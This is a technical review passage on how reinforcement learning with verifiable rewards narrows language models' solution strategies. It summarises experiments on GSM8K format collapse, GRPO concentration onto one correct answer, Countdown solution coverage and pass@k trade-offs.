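The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. In pretraining, they learned to predict a mixture of mathematical web pages, mathematical code and one or more of these sets of questions and answers:

| Dataset | Pairs | Form of the solutions | How the search recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Python function | A fixed function name |
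| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code inside a short text | Tags around the code |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Natural language | Neither of the other marks |

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 training questions. The evaluator ran any code in a solution and rewarded only correct final answers. Most runs used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which resembles GRPO but takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. The model made eight attempts at each question and went through the whole set ten times, or for ten *epochs*. The shares and success rates come from GSM8K's separate test questions.

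Here, each format counts as a strategy, though format is only a rough stand-in for method. Programs in the two code formats can do the same arithmetic, so a model that stops using a format does not necessarily lose a way of reasoning. Natural language is also the default label for any answer that matches neither code format, so it includes garbled answers.

### One format takes over

The main run started from a 150-million-parameter model that had been trained on all three datasets. Within the first epoch, the model was writing almost exclusively in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy rose fastest over the same period. Training raised accuracy under majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer among 64 samples, by about 5 percentage points. Pass@64 fell slightly late in the run.

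When Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 under PPO, keeping the policy closer to the pretrained model, TinyGSM still dominated but some natural-language solutions survived. The model kept this second format with almost no loss in final first-attempt accuracy, and pass@64 stayed stable. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as 0.001. Under GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM even with the stronger penalty. Zhao and colleagues think the two algorithms differed because their PPO software subtracts the penalty from the reward, while their GRPO software includes it in the loss.

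Variety also shrank within the winning format. Another 150-million-parameter model, pretrained only on TinyGSM, at first mixed single and double quotation marks around the comment that restates the question, but came to use only one kind during PPO. Python treats the two alike, so the choice did not directly affect the evaluator's score. Drift could produce this result, as could tie-breaking by the ordinary gradient or what geneticists call *hitchhiking*, in which a neutral variant spreads because it occurs in the same copies as a useful one. The experiment does not distinguish among the three.

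### Can share and accuracy predict the winner?

Two more runs are a harder test of the replicator equation. Both used 150-million-parameter models pretrained on TinyGSM plus repeated passes over OpenMathInstruct1. After four passes, the model wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM became dominant within the first epoch of PPO. After eight passes, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was again the more accurate format, but OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant. The model ended with lower accuracy than in the four-pass run, and its accuracy dropped further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning.

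The replicator equation can explain the four-pass run. If fitness equals accuracy and stays constant, TinyGSM must win because it is the more accurate format. Starting at 28 to 62 instead of even makes TinyGSM take only 17% longer to reach 99 to 1. By the same reasoning, TinyGSM should also have won the eight-pass run, but it lost.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same prediction in a different way. They found that models trained on number puzzles, long sums and hard mathematics shifted towards their more successful reasoning patterns, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes barely changed. They then proved, for a simplified model with fixed success rates, that the most successful pattern eventually dominates. This can take extremely long if that pattern is rare at the start, but the best pattern has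 a 5% share in their example of a slow start, while TinyGSM had over 25%.

The ordinary gradient described in the previous section favours common arms, but the effect is too weak to rescue OpenMathInstruct1. Suppose a simple softmax learner starts with shares of 62%, 28% and 10%, and the first two formats are equally accurate while the third is worse. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the split between the first two has moved from 69–31 to only about 82–18. TinyGSM's actual lead in accuracy would have pushed the split the other way.

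Chance is not a good explanation either. A format with 28% of the probability is very unlikely to be missing from a batch of 64 attempts. Zhao and colleagues also repeated both runs with GRPO and got the same two winners. If each winner had been determined by drift alone, with odds equal to the starting shares, the probability of these four results would have been about 3%. This doesn't rule out accidents in pretraining, though, because the GRPO runs started from the same pretrained models.

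The more common format does not always win either. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR tends to reinforce whichever correct solution is already most probable under the base model, and that strategies from easily solved problems spread to other problems. The eight-pass run fits that description, but the four-pass run contradicts it, at least for formats.

So the two models must differ in something that their starting shares and test accuracies do not capture. They may differ in accuracy on the *training* questions, which are what the evaluator scores. OpenMathInstruct1 derives from the training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder collection, and eight passes over it may have let the model memorise answers in that format. OpenMathInstruct1 could then have had higher fitness during training but lower accuracy on the test, and selection would have followed the replicator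 equation exactly while making the model worse. TinyGSM also derives from GSM8K's training questions, but the model was trained on it for only one pass. A breakdown of training rewards by format would show whether this happened, but the published curves cover only test questions.

Training reward can fail to predict test accuracy. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model twice from the same early checkpoint, changing only the random seed. The two reward curves were nearly identical, but one run improved substantially on GSM8K's test questions, while the other improved little on the first attempt and got worse on pass@32. The problem disappeared at later checkpoints.

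Another possible explanation is that fitness changes during training. A format that starts with lower accuracy may improve faster and overtake the others, which its initial accuracy would not predict. GRPO runs on the three-dataset model may show such a reversal. The model first moved towards natural language, then abruptly switched to TinyGSM as overall accuracy dropped, and later recovered. This could not happen if fitness values were constant. Changing fitness is a less natural explanation of the eight-pass run, because test accuracy fell as OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant. I would therefore not assume that every exception has the same cause.

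### A different winner at one billion parameters

The larger models also converged on one format, but a different one from the smaller models. With all three datasets in pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model ended up using natural language. That format had the smallest share at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM, so this run is an even clearer exception than the eight-pass one. Natural language also won when the mixture contained only TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, again despite starting with lower accuracy. With TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the large model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, while the small one had converged on TinyGSM. The large model also finished with better accuracy.

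Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, while a small one relies on simple, predictable code. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports results that fit this idea. After training on the TinyGSM dataset, a pretrained model with 125 million parameters scored 63.3%, and one with 1.3 billion scored 68.2%. Ten times as many parameters added only about 5 points, so TinyGSM's code format already suits a small model and leaves a large one little room to improve. If natural language leaves more room, its fitness could overtake TinyGSM's during training. A strategy's rate of improvement would then matter as much as its initial accuracy.

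### Why expert iteration narrows more slowly

*Expert iteration* trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions instead of using a reward-weighted update. Zhao and colleagues had a model write 64 solutions to each training question, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned on the rest. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next batch of solutions, but each round of fine-tuning started from the original pretrained model.

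Three rounds of expert iteration shifted the 150-million-parameter models only modestly towards TinyGSM and left them less accurate than PPO did. Starting from a model pretrained with eight passes over TinyGSM, PPO reached almost 60% on GSM8K, while expert iteration was still below 45%. Two rounds on the larger models gave small gains and a mild drift towards natural language.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow shift to the repeated restarts, which keep returning the model to its original mix. The small number of rounds may matter as much. If one format is right 40% of the time and another 30%, and fine-tuning copies the correct solutions perfectly, each round multiplies the ratio of their shares by 4/3, so three rounds turn an even split into only 70–30. PPO, by contrast, makes more than a hundred updates in its first epoch. Removing duplicates could also slow the dominant format's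 growth, because a format with predictable wording produces more identical solutions and so loses more copies.

Imitation has another weakness that could help explain the lower accuracy. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, a close relative of expert iteration, on puzzles in which the model shortens a string of letters by known rules, so every step could be checked. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. A correct solution may contain a harmless invalid step, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO also uses failed attempts at the same problem, so it makes a step less likely if the step is more common in failures than in successes. In these puzzles, the variety removed by GRPO's stronger selection was mostly bad.

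### Where one winner is not the outcome

One format seems able to take over only if it suits most of the problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built a task where no single format does. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model two ways of solving arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. *Forward* reasoning applies the operations in order, and *backward* reasoning starts from the result and undoes them. In some problems the model had to find the result of a calculation, which suits forward reasoning, and in others it had to find an unknown starting number, which suits backward reasoning.

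The model initially picked a method at random. After GRPO on longer problems, it matched method to problem and answered at least 95% of each kind correctly. Models that knew only forward reasoning stalled at about 60% overall, and those that knew only backward reasoning at about 50%. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the training mix to 75% or 90% calculation problems, the share of forward reasoning closely tracked the share of calculation problems. The model had kept both strategies and used each where it worked, although the total alone would suggest that one was crowding out the other. Selection had acted separately on each kind of problem, which requires the model to tell the kinds apart.

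*Echo Chamber* also makes a broader claim in its title, that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours from pretraining. Later experiments partly support this. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch. On easy puzzles, GRPO raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and occasionally fell.

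Whether reinforcement learning lowers pass@k may depend on the model's earlier training data. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to their pretrained models raised both first-attempt accuracy and pass@32 on GSM8K. Pass@32 fell only when they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions. The slight fall in pass@64 that Zhao and colleagues found is consistent with this, because their models' pretraining data included solutions derived from GSM8K's training questions.

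Abdulsalam and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the amplification view. Their model was pretrained only on single steps, yet under GRPO it learned valid shortcuts that combined several steps into one. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) reconciles these results by looking at what the model can do before training. If it already produces complete correct solutions, as Zhao and colleagues' models did, reinforcement learning mostly amplifies them. If it knows the parts but seldom combines them, reinforcement learning can develop a new ability, provided that the model produces complete solutions often enough to be rewarded. Qu tested three small models, and some that had mastered every part still failed to improve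 because none of their attempts in training combined the parts correctly. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining them was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

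## Arithmetic puzzles with several correct answers

The competing formats in the previous section differed in accuracy, so selection could explain at least some of the winners. But many problems have several correct answers that earn the same reward. The replicator equation keeps such answers in their starting proportions, yet RLVR often leaves a model with only one or a few of them. Very small learners show how this happens. A program can list every solution to an arithmetic puzzle, so we can use these puzzles to measure how much variety a language model loses.

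### Equal rewards, unequal updates

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a softmax learner on a fixed list of possible outputs, three of them correct. The objective was the total probability of the correct outputs, so a learner that always gives the same correct answer does as well as one that uses all three equally. Training still moved the probability onto the correct answer that had been most likely at the start.

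Common answers gain more because the learner samples them more often. In a group of K attempts, an answer with probability π appears Kπ times on average, and each copy of a correct answer earns the same advantage. If every answer has its own score, one GRPO step changes that score by the learning rate times the total advantage of the answer's copies (leaving aside GRPO's limit on large changes). Here is one such step for a group of eight, with a learning rate of 1/8:

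| Answer | Probability before | Copies in the group | Advantage per copy | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 50% | 5 | 0.38 | 57.7% |
| B (correct) | 20% | 2 | 0.38 | 20.0% |
| C (correct) | 10% | 0 | none | 9.1% |
| D (wrong) | 20% | 1 | −2.65 | 13.1% |

A and B are equally correct, but the ratio of their probabilities rises from 2.5 to 2.9. C loses probability only because it did not appear in the group, which happens in 43% of groups of this size. Lochab and colleagues show that, on average, the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities grows in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. A larger lead therefore grows faster, which is also how the ordinary gradient breaks ties between bandit arms.

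Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, most groups don't contain it. With K = 8, an answer at 0.1% appears in about one group in 125. Lochab and colleagues call this the sampling threshold, and they describe the loss below it as irreversible because an answer the learner never samples gets no advantage. "Irreversible" is a little strong, since the answer keeps some probability and may still be sampled, but the wait can easily be longer than a training run.

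Starting with equal probabilities for the answers doesn't prevent the collapse. When Lochab and colleagues started their learner this way, it collapsed onto an arbitrary answer. By chance, a group soon contains more copies of one answer than of another, and the next updates enlarge the difference.

The self-improvement process has been compared to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour, but this comparison understates the effect. In the simplest urn, which starts with one red and one black ball, the share of red settles at a random level between 0 and 1, so both colours remain, and red's expected share never changes. Ordinary softmax updates also push towards whichever answer is ahead, which can lead that answer to displace the others.

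With equal rewards, the natural gradient raises the scores of all correct answers by the same amount on average, so the expected log-ratio between any two stays constant. Random sampling can still eliminate a correct answer, as it did with bandit arms. Under ordinary updates, chance only has to produce a small initial lead, which the updates then widen.

### What a finite group leaves out

In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the objective from the effect of sampling. Their objective includes a KL penalty of weight β. With unlimited samples, the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(A/β), where A is the answer's advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. All correct answers have the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, and Fan and colleagues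 prove that none of them decreases.

With a group of G samples, the exponent becomes NA/(βG), where N is the number of copies of the answer in the group. The table above uses the same formula, with the learning rate in place of 1/(βG). An answer missing from the group has N = 0, so only the rescaling affects it. If the sum before rescaling, Z′, is greater than 1, as it is in the table (1.10), every missing answer loses probability, right or wrong. A single gradient step generally will not reach this optimum, but it moves the policy toward it.

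Fan and colleagues prove that Z′ exceeds 1 if a group contains both right and wrong answers and every right one is more probable than every wrong one. This is typical of problems that the model already handles well, so rare solutions are most at risk on those problems. On a hard problem, unsampled answers can gain probability. Suppose a wrong answer has 60% of the probability and appears six times in a group of eight, while a correct answer with 20% appears twice. With β = 1, Z′ is 0.90, so another correct answer, which was not sampled, rises from 5% to 5.6%. This contradicts a step in the proof by Lochab and colleagues, who assume that an unsampled answer can only lose probability.

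The narrowing stops when a GRPO group contains only correct answers, because such a group produces no update. A single mistake in a group of eight restarts it, because each of the seven correct answers then has an advantage of 0.38, and the most common one gains the most in total. As mistakes become rarer, these updates do too, so the narrowing slows down.

Plain policy gradient doesn't subtract a group average, so it has no such brake. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to write routes through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and then kept losing variety until it wrote only one route for each pair of endpoints. Its accuracy on new pairs also fell as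 variety declined.

This later loss is drift. Once all routes are valid, the average update is zero because a route's gains when the model samples it balance its losses when the model samples another. The scores still change at random, which on average moves them further apart. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's expected distance from an even spread never shrinks at this stage.

Q-learning estimates the value of each possible next step instead of making rewarded steps more probable. When the model was trained this way, all valid next steps approached the same value, so it kept several routes in use. This worked only with rewards for individual steps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero when only the finished route earned a reward.

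### How the loss spreads between problems

A neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that favours one method on an algebra problem also changes the model's behaviour on similar problems. This would not happen if each problem had its own scores in a table. Fan and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions about how the gradients align, scores can rise more on the second problem for methods sampled on the first than for unsampled methods. Rescaling the scores into probabilities then makes the unsampled methods less likely. A correct method can therefore become rare on a problem the model has not been trained on.

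One test of the idea used a small classifier with four labels: Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. It was trained only on an example of a Persian cat, with both Cat and Persian accepted as correct. In every setting, the classifier collapsed onto one of these two labels, and early sampling luck determined which. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The collapse was fastest with raw rewards and slowest with division by the standard deviation, as in GRPO.

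Fan and colleagues also tracked the probability that the classifier would correctly label a Siamese cat, which it never saw in training. That probability fell, and it fell faster when the Siamese and Persian cats had more similar features. Larger groups slowed the collapse on the training example but made this probability fall faster. However, Siamese was a wrong label for the Persian example, so training actively penalised it. The result therefore shows that penalties spread through shared parameters, but it doesn't show whether a loss caused by missing samples would spread too.

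### Counting every solution

Countdown is a number puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used a solver to list every valid solution, counting solutions that differ only in the order of additions or multiplications as one. A second solver with separate code produced identical lists for 500 problems. Zhou and Li used the lists to measure *solution coverage*, the share of all valid solutions that a model produces in a fixed number of attempts, which they set at 320 per problem.

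They trained one model of 3 billion parameters with PPO, making one attempt at a problem each time it came up and using no KL penalty. These are its results on 150 test problems:

| PPO checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 25 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
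| Step 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The second run was a public series of GRPO checkpoints, which started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Zhou and Li tested it on the 135 problems that could not have been in its training data:

| GRPO checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
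|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| Step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Under PPO, first-attempt accuracy rose more than fivefold between steps 50 and 275, while coverage fell by two thirds. Compared with the untrained model, pass@256 ended higher, though well below its peak, and coverage ended about the same. However, the untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in the required format, so much of the early rise may reflect better formatting, and the low starting figure is a poor measure of how many solutions the model could have found.

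Formatting failures also contributed to the drop in coverage. At step 50, the model solved 91 of the 150 problems at least once in 320 attempts. By step 275, it solved 58 of these and no others. It never wrote a readable final answer on the 33 lost problems, and it still solved none of them when given 2,048 attempts at each. These 33 problems account for slightly more than half of the drop in coverage. The rest is narrowing on the 58 problems the model could still solve, where coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6% while first-attempt accuracy rose from 11.7% to 73.7%.

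The GRPO run gives a cleaner comparison, because at least 90% of its answers had the right format at both checkpoints. It also shows that early gains in accuracy need not reduce coverage. On a separate set of 300 problems, with 64 attempts each, first-attempt accuracy rose from 14% at step 25 to 32% at step 100, and coverage rose from 36% to 39%. By step 450, accuracy had reached 52% and coverage had fallen to 26%.

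None of the test problems in either run appeared in training, so the model must have lost the solutions through changes to parameters it shares across problems. This is stronger evidence that the loss spreads across problems than the cat classifier provides.

### Openings that the model stops trying

A model may stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li call the first a failure of *access* and the second a failure of *execution*. To tell them apart, they grouped solutions by opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and counted each opening as a strategy. The chance of solving a problem through an opening is the chance of choosing that opening times the chance of finishing correctly from there.

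Their first test measured the probability the model assigned to the solver's valid solutions. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, the log-probability per token fell by 4.50 in the part of the solution before the first operation and by 0.28 in the part after it, a 16-fold difference. For GRPO, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71, an 11-fold difference. These ratios exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the part before the first operation is much shorter. Summed over all the tokens in each part, the PPO drops were 8.5 and 3.1, so the part before the first operation accounts for about three quarters of the total.

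The second test supplied the opening. Zhou and Li added a short cue such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let the model continue. The table shows how often it then completed a valid solution with the chosen opening:

| Model | No cue | Opening supplied | First calculation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 0.9% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 1.8% | 21.2% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 5.6% | 13.1% | 14.3% |
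| GRPO, step 450 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 22.5% |

In both runs, the model became better at finishing from a given opening while its own choice of openings narrowed. An opening also supplies part of the answer. About 7% of all possible continuations from it reach the target, so a 21.2% success rate is roughly three times the rate for random arithmetic. On the harder four-number problems, the late PPO model finished only 4.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for random continuations.

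The most direct evidence comes from 28 openings that had at least 5% of the probability at step 50 but never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, the late model finished 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier one, so it could still complete these solutions but had stopped starting them on its own. Missing solutions were harder to recover in a broader set of 276 openings, where the late model finished only 9% of the time.

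Access explains the loss of variety better than it explains the gain in accuracy. Zhou and Li attribute about a third of the change in the PPO model's chance of solving a problem to its shift between openings and two thirds to better execution. Training therefore did more than choose among solutions the model could already produce reliably.

The openings also differed in fitness. When the model was given openings at step 275, it finished 22% of the time from those it rarely chose itself and 31% of the time from the others. Selection could have favoured the more reliable openings, or the model could have become more reliable on them through practice. The PPO results come from a single seed. Several runs with different seeds would help to separate the two explanations, because the winning openings should vary between runs if they won by luck but stay mostly the same if selection favoured them.

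If the narrowing happens mostly at the start of a solution, a remedy should change how the model begins. Zhou and Li tried several on 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each:

| Change to the step-275 model | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Average layers 20–28 with their step-50 values | 30.5% | 15.2% |
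| Take half of the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging some of the layers raised coverage by 37% without a measurable loss of accuracy, but the model still missed most solutions. In *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training*, Zhou (2026) made a similar change to the GRPO model, partly reversing what training had done to layers 16–32. Coverage in 64 attempts rose from 20.3% to 34.0%, but first-attempt accuracy fell from 43.0% to 31.6%. Applying this reversal only while the model chose its opening gave 28.9% coverage and 36.6% accuracy.

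Zhou and Li also divided the PPO model's attempts evenly among the valid openings, with the model building on its own failed attempts. With the same token budget, this raised coverage by 7.7 percentage points over ordinary resampling at step 275 but made no difference at step 50. Spreading attempts helps once the model has stopped spreading them itself, but this version needs a solver to supply the openings.

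### Training that keeps more solutions

A model can learn Countdown without narrowing this much. Zhou and Li fine-tuned the GRPO run's starting model on the solver's solutions to 8,000 other problems. With up to four different solutions per problem, the model reached a first-attempt accuracy of 33.3% and a coverage of 70.9%. The final GRPO model was more accurate, at 42.9%, but its coverage was only 26.8%. Coverage rose with the number of solutions per problem, from 47.1% with one to 76.6% with eight.

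The result for one solution per problem is weaker evidence for supervised training than it appears, because that model's first-attempt accuracy was only 12.0%, and its accuracy and coverage nearly match those of the GRPO run at step 25. The advantage of supervised training is much clearer with several solutions per problem, but then the solver has already found the variety that a self-improvement loop would have to find or preserve on its own.

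Reinforcement learning can also cause a smaller loss of variety. OLMo-3 is an open 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained first on worked answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with RLVR. Zhou and Li sampled the model after each stage on six mathematics benchmarks. They could not list every solution to these problems, so they measured the entropy of the first calculation instead. In the RLVR stage, average first-attempt accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.3%, while this entropy fell by 10%, from 1.27 to 1.14. In Qwen2.5-7B, which went straight from pretraining to RLVR, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 51.0% and the entropy fell by 30%, from 1.06 to 0.74.

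One can solve a word problem about baking cookies by working backwards from the final number or by writing an equation. The original Qwen model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers, but after RLVR it did so in none of 64. OLMo-3 still worked backwards in 6 of 64 after its final stage. The two models differ in their data and training recipes as well as in the order of the stages, so the comparison does not show which of these differences preserved the variety.

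Zhou tested a broad starting point more directly by running GRPO on a Countdown model that had learned from four worked solutions per problem. Coverage in 64 attempts barely changed, from 60.3% to 59.5%, and first-attempt accuracy rose from 30.7% to 32.1%. This seems to conflict with an experiment by Zhou and Li, who continued training a similar model with GRPO for 500 steps. They reported that concentration had returned, citing an average response entropy of only 0.085 over the last 100 updates.

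However, low token entropy is compatible with high coverage. If 0.085 is an average per token, as is usual, a response of 100 tokens has a total entropy of 8.5, enough for about 5,000 equally likely responses. Zhou's result shows that GRPO does not always destroy variety, but it is weak evidence that a broad start protects a model during substantial learning. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points in that run, compared with 31 between the first and last checkpoints of the public GRPO run, so the policy may have changed very little.

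## Competition mathematics: better first tries, fewer problems solved in many tries

Nobody can list every way to solve a competition mathematics problem, as a solver can list every answer to a Countdown puzzle, so researchers usually compare pass@k before and after RLVR. If training removed only bad or redundant solutions, the trained model should solve at least as many problems as the original (*base*) model at any number of attempts.

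### Base models overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other groups had already trained versions of these models with RLVR, mostly on GSM8K and MATH. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

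The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Even a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

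They also trained their own model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. First-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8, which amounts to a larger population, raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

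RLVR improved results on some problems and worsened them on others. On Minerva, it raised the success rate on many problems from low to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems that the model never solved. On AIME, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had not taught these models new ways of reasoning.

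As further support, they measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using *perplexity*, which averages over all the tokens in an answer. The answers were highly predictable. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two problems and because an average can hide a single unlikely step that makes a solution practically unreachable for the base model. If a 1,000-token answer begins with a step that the base model takes once in a million attempts, that step raises the answer's perplexity by only 1.4%.

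A model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every k. Those solutions bring in strategies from outside that selection on the model's own attempts might never find.

### Is pass@k a fair test?

A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where random guessing is very unlikely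 to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

A model may still be able to solve a problem that it fails to solve in 256 attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, all 256 fail 77% of the time. Pass@k can therefore show how rare correct solutions have become, but it can't establish that they have disappeared.

The base model's lead is also of little use to someone without an answer key, who would have to find one correct answer among hundreds. Yang Yu argued in 2025 that pass@k is a tool for diagnosing exploration, not a goal to train for. But losing those rare correct answers matters more in a self-improvement loop, because the evaluator can pick them out and a method that never appears in a batch cannot earn a reward.

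Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, as measured by entropy. This improved pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's. One would expect this result if the model had lost methods as well as variety in wording, since a higher temperature can only spread probability over outputs that are still reasonably likely under the model.

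The main counterevidence comes from *ProRL* (2025), which combined much longer training with a KL penalty, periodic resets of the reference model and a wide mix of tasks. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, cites it as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. The small-model experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning can expand this range.

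Newer results on competition mathematics are mixed. Liu reproduces curves from Todd Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Omni-MATH, the GRPO-trained model led the base model by 14.9 points at k = 1, 10.4 at k = 16 and 3.0 at k = 64, but trailed it by 0.8 points at k = 256. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the curves did not cross at any k up to 256. They might cross at a larger k, but for most practical purposes training had improved the model on that benchmark.

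### What a first-attempt gain costs

When pass@1 rises, the drop in the number of problems solved in many tries depends on how far the collapse has gone. In the earlier example, a model picks at random between strategy A, which solves 60% of the problems, and strategy B, which solves the other 40%.

| Share of A | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 55.0% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
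| 90% | 58.0% | 82.8% | 100.0% |
| 99% | 59.8% | 63.1% | 96.9% |
| 99.9% | 60.0% | 60.3% | 69.0% |

Moving from an even mix to 99% A raises pass@1 by about 10 points and lowers pass@8 by more than 36. Most of the drop in pass@8 comes late. Pass@8 falls by less than 4 points during the first half of the gain in pass@1, while going from 90% to 99.9% A lowers pass@8 by 22 points and raises pass@1 by only 2.

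Liu generalises this trade. Let q(x, j) be the chance that strategy j solves problem x, and let fⱼ be the strategy's average success over all problems. The model uses strategy j with probability wⱼ, which is the same for every problem. Training for a time τ gives

wⱼ(τ) = wⱼ(0) e^(τfⱼ) / Σₖ wₖ(0) e^(τfₖ).

Liu calls this an *exponential tilt*. It is the solution of the replicator equation when each strategy's fitness is constant. In the example, the ratio of A to B grows as e^(0.2τ), so an even mix reaches 99 to 1 when τ is about 23.

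Liu calls a change in the mix of strategies a *free lunch* if it raises the chance of solving at least one problem and lowers it for none. This is impossible under *exclusive specialisation*, where each strategy can solve some problems that no others can. Any change takes probability from at least one strategy, so the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that only that strategy can solve.

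More generally, there is no free lunch if and only if we can give every problem a positive weight such that all strategies have the same weighted score. Such weights rule out a free lunch because any mix of strategies also has that score, so if success on one problem rises, success on another must fall. In the example, we can give A's problems half of the total weight and B's problems the other half. Liu proves the converse, that such weights always exist when there is no free lunch, using Stiemke's lemma, a standard theorem on linear inequalities.

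It is not enough for each strategy to be the best at something. In Liu's counterexample, each of three strategies is the best on one problem, but the third does nearly as well as the specialists on the other two:

| | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Near-generalist | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% | 95.3% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% | 95.3% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

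A model that starts from the even mix and collapses completely onto the near-generalist does better on all three problems. Whether strategy collapse hurts performance therefore depends on how much the surviving strategy's abilities overlap with those of the lost strategies, and can't be determined from the number lost alone.

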